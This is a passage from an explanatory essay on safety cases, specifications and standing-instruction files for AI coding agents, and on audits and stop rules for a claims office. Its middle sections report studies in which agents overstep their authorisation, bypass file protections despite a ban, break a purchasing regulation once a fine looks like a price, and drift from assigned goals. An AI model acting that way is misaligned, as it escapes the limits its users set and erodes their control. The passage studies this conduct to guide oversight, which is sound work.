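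The main claim might be that the ferry's automatic gates will not injure a passenger. One supporting claim is that a gate stops when it touches someone, with a report of 200 tests as evidence. A reader can then check whether the tests support the claim. If all 200 tests used an adult-sized dummy, the report doesn't show that the gate will stop for a small child.

The method can fail when people treat the document as the goal. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case had been completed the year before, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in The Nimrod Review (2009) that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The safety case left many hazards unresolved and missed the ones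 that probably caused the fire. This is close to goal displacement, caused partly by complacency about a reliable machine.

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also complained that most writing on the subject explained how to prepare safety cases but didn't evaluate whether they worked. One remedy for the bias is to have someone else argue that the system is unsafe. But even a sound safety case covers only its top claim, so the ferry's gates could be safe and still shut out hospital patients.

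### Written specifications for AI agents

Programmers have recently begun to write similar documents for AI agents. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent agree on a written specification before the agent writes the code. The specification is meant to preserve intentions that would otherwise be lost when the chat session ends.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public software projects. Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared working with and without specifications reported on Reddit that using them took about twice as long and two to three times as many tokens. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was better.

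The project records suggest that people rarely return to specifications:

- 81.5 per cent of the files had only one recorded version.
- 98.3 per cent of those with a recorded history had a single author.
- Bots wrote 68.5 per cent of the line-by-line comments on them.

The first figure overstates the neglect, because a file can lose its history when someone moves it, and the most common tool moves every completed change to an archive. But interviewees also said specifications went out of date as the code changed, and most who used other people's tools read only parts of the specifications or had another agent review them.

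Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that ends a user's session after 30 minutes while the code allows 60. The agent may have failed to follow the specification, or someone may have changed the limit on purpose and forgotten to update the document. An automatic check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which figure is right. Knowing the reason for the limit, such as that clinic staff share computers, would help. Leveson wanted engineers to write down such reasons, but most of the archived records were agents' descriptions of what had changed, not why.

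*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found something similar in student projects. Agents wrote most of the specifications, and students or agents edited only 12 per cent of them after coding began. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders, which seem to have served only to satisfy a process that called for specifications.

Writing a specification may still help the person who writes it. Some interviewees found out what they wanted by answering the agent's questions and correcting its draft. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this process may explain more of the benefit than the document itself. They propose testing this by having developers write a specification and then withholding it from the agent. If they are right, a developer who lets an agent write the specification and only skims it loses most of the benefit.

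### Do agents follow standing instructions?

Developers also give agents standing instructions, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of each task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects that had such files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and AI-generated files lowered it by about 2, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Both kinds of file increased costs by roughly a fifth. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, though it could have missed an effect of up to 10 or 15 points.

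Telling an agent the purpose of its work may still be useful despite these results. Success meant passing tests, and Gloaguen and colleagues had given every task a detailed description, which left little for the file to clarify. The agents did follow the files' instructions, so they will also follow bad ones. For example, they used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

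Instructions about what an agent may not touch have a clearer effect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised in 17.1 per cent of runs without an explicit statement of the authorisation, and in none with one. The software around the model also mattered. A product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products. But a written ban doesn't work on every model. When Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, prohibited agents from bypassing file protections, two of three models stopped doing so and the third continued.

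An agent is less likely to follow a rule that conflicts with something else it has been told to value. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models in the role of a cost-conscious purchasing assistant. A regulation required them to use certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much. Ten models always obeyed when the rule was given as a plain command. When they were also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five still always obeyed, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent. It seems to have treated the fine as a price. Across all the conditions, including pressure from managers and colleagues, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best.

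Most of these models were small or inexpensive, so the figures may not apply to the strongest ones. In 96 per cent of violations the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring because a reviewer could find it there.

An agent can also lose track of its goal during a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found some drift in every agent tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which managed a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit and kept to that goal almost perfectly over 30 steps, despite messages urging them to put the environment first. But several drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already done so. A clearer statement of the goal helped some models, GPT-5-mini most of all. A company that hands work from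 one agent to another should therefore restate the goal and check the work already done, since the new agent may copy its predecessor's mistakes.

Asking an agent to explain its instructions is a poor test of whether it will follow them. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents had to learn a rule and apply it to computer or robot tasks. On a set of tasks where a video showed the rule, they identified it correctly but failed to carry it out in 53 to 69 per cent of cases.

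Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that specific limits change what agents do. They give much weaker evidence that a written purpose keeps the finished work closer to what users wanted, because none of them followed users long enough to test this.

### Measures, audits and the power to stop

An organisation can also arrange its measures so that people are more likely to notice when work serves its purpose less well. The arguments for this come mainly from management practice and past failures.

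One method is to pair each measure with another that would get worse if people pursued the first too hard. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, recommended this in High Output Management (1983). A warehouse that tracks how little stock it holds should also track how often it runs out. The ferry company could report both punctual departures and passengers left behind. Staff at the Phoenix veterans' hospital had proposed a similar pairing for its waiting times. Pairing does little good if bonuses depend on only one of the two measures.

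Someone also has to examine outcomes, and it should be someone who gains nothing from high volume or a low error count. American states check samples of their own food-aid decisions, and the federal government used to pay bonuses to states with few errors. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased these reviews to make their error rates look lower. An audit is also a measure, so it needs the same protection from distortion as any other measure.

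An expiry date forces managers to justify a measure again or let it lapse. If the Chinese medical-device company's query quota had expired after two months, the company would probably have kept most of the benefit, which was getting employees to try the assistant. Renewal can become automatic, so whoever wants to keep the measure should have to show how it has served the purpose.

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the work. Toyota lets assembly workers pull a cord when they see a problem, and the line halts if nobody can fix it in time. The analyst in Phoenix who objected to calling the waiting-time programme a success could only send an email. Even people who have this authority are reluctant to use it if it costs them their bonus or annoys their colleagues, which is a good reason to set the conditions for stopping in advance.

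### One page for the claims office

The claims office could combine these methods on a single page and record a reason for each entry, so that a later manager can tell when an entry no longer applies.

| Entry | What the office writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay customers what their policy entitles them to, before the wait puts them in debt | Families need the money for repairs and rent |
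| Measure | Claims closed each week, always reported with the share of sampled decisions that were wrong | Fast decisions help only if they are right |
| Audit | People outside the claims department decide 100 randomly chosen claims again each week | Claims managers' bonuses depend on volume |
| Expiry | The target for closed claims ends after six months unless the board renews it | The target exists to clear a backlog |
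| Stop rule | If 10 or more of the 100 are wrong, the head of audit switches off the machine's suggestions until staff find the cause | At a 10 per cent error rate, the machine does more harm than good |

The last reason depends on the judgement that a wrong decision does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. A manager who thinks the figure is five should argue for a different threshold, and because the reason is written down, she can see which judgement to dispute.

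At 20 minutes a claim, the audit takes about 33 hours a week, or nearly one full-time job. If each decision has the same chance of being wrong, the binomial distribution gives the probability that the audit finds 10 or more errors among 100 decisions and triggers the stop rule.

| True error rate | Rule fires in a given week | Rule fires within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 55% | 96% |
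| 20% | 99.8% | Almost certain |

The rule would stop a machine with a 20 per cent error rate almost immediately. At 10 per cent, it would miss the problem in nearly half of all weeks, and each officer would make about 120 wrong decisions in each of those weeks, but it would probably catch the problem within a month. At 5 per cent, which is as good as the officers' work by hand, it would stop the machine about one and a half times a year on average. After each of these false alarms, officers would have to work without the machine and would close only a fifth as many claims.

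Halting at 8 errors instead of 10 would catch a 10 per cent error rate in 79 per cent of weeks, but it would also cause false alarms in 13 per cent of weeks at a 5 per cent error rate. A larger sample would improve both figures but would require more auditors. The office should choose the threshold and sample size before it sees any results, because a manager with a backlog and 10 errors will be tempted to decide that one of them doesn't count.

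### What counts as a wrong decision?

The calculation assumes that auditors can recognise a wrong decision. Suppose they check only whether officers followed the procedure, including the 14-day limit on reporting water damage. In an average sample, they find 4 decisions that broke the procedure. They miss another 12 that followed it but refused customers who had reported the damage as promptly as they could and were therefore covered by the policy.

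| How the auditors define "wrong" | Average errors in 100 decisions | Rule fires in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| The officer broke the procedure | 4 | 0.7% |
| The customer did not get what the policy promised | 16 | 97% |

The rule would halt the machine about once in three years under the first definition and probably in the first week under the second, even with the same claims, officers and sample. Under the first definition, the office would also have a long record of good audits to show a regulator. A bigger sample would not help auditors who use that definition, since it would only give them a more precise measurement of the wrong thing.

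Auditors therefore need to start from the policy and the customer's circumstances, and decide each claim before they see what the officer did. This takes longer than checking that the officer followed the procedure, and auditors will sometimes disagree about what "promptly" means. Those disagreements are useful because they show where the office's procedure has settled a question that the policy left open.

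Even then, the sample contains only claims that somebody decided. It leaves out customers who gave up halfway through the form, or who heard about the 14-day limit and never applied, much as the waiting times in Phoenix left out veterans without an appointment. To find these customers, the office would have to call some of the people who started a claim and didn't finish.
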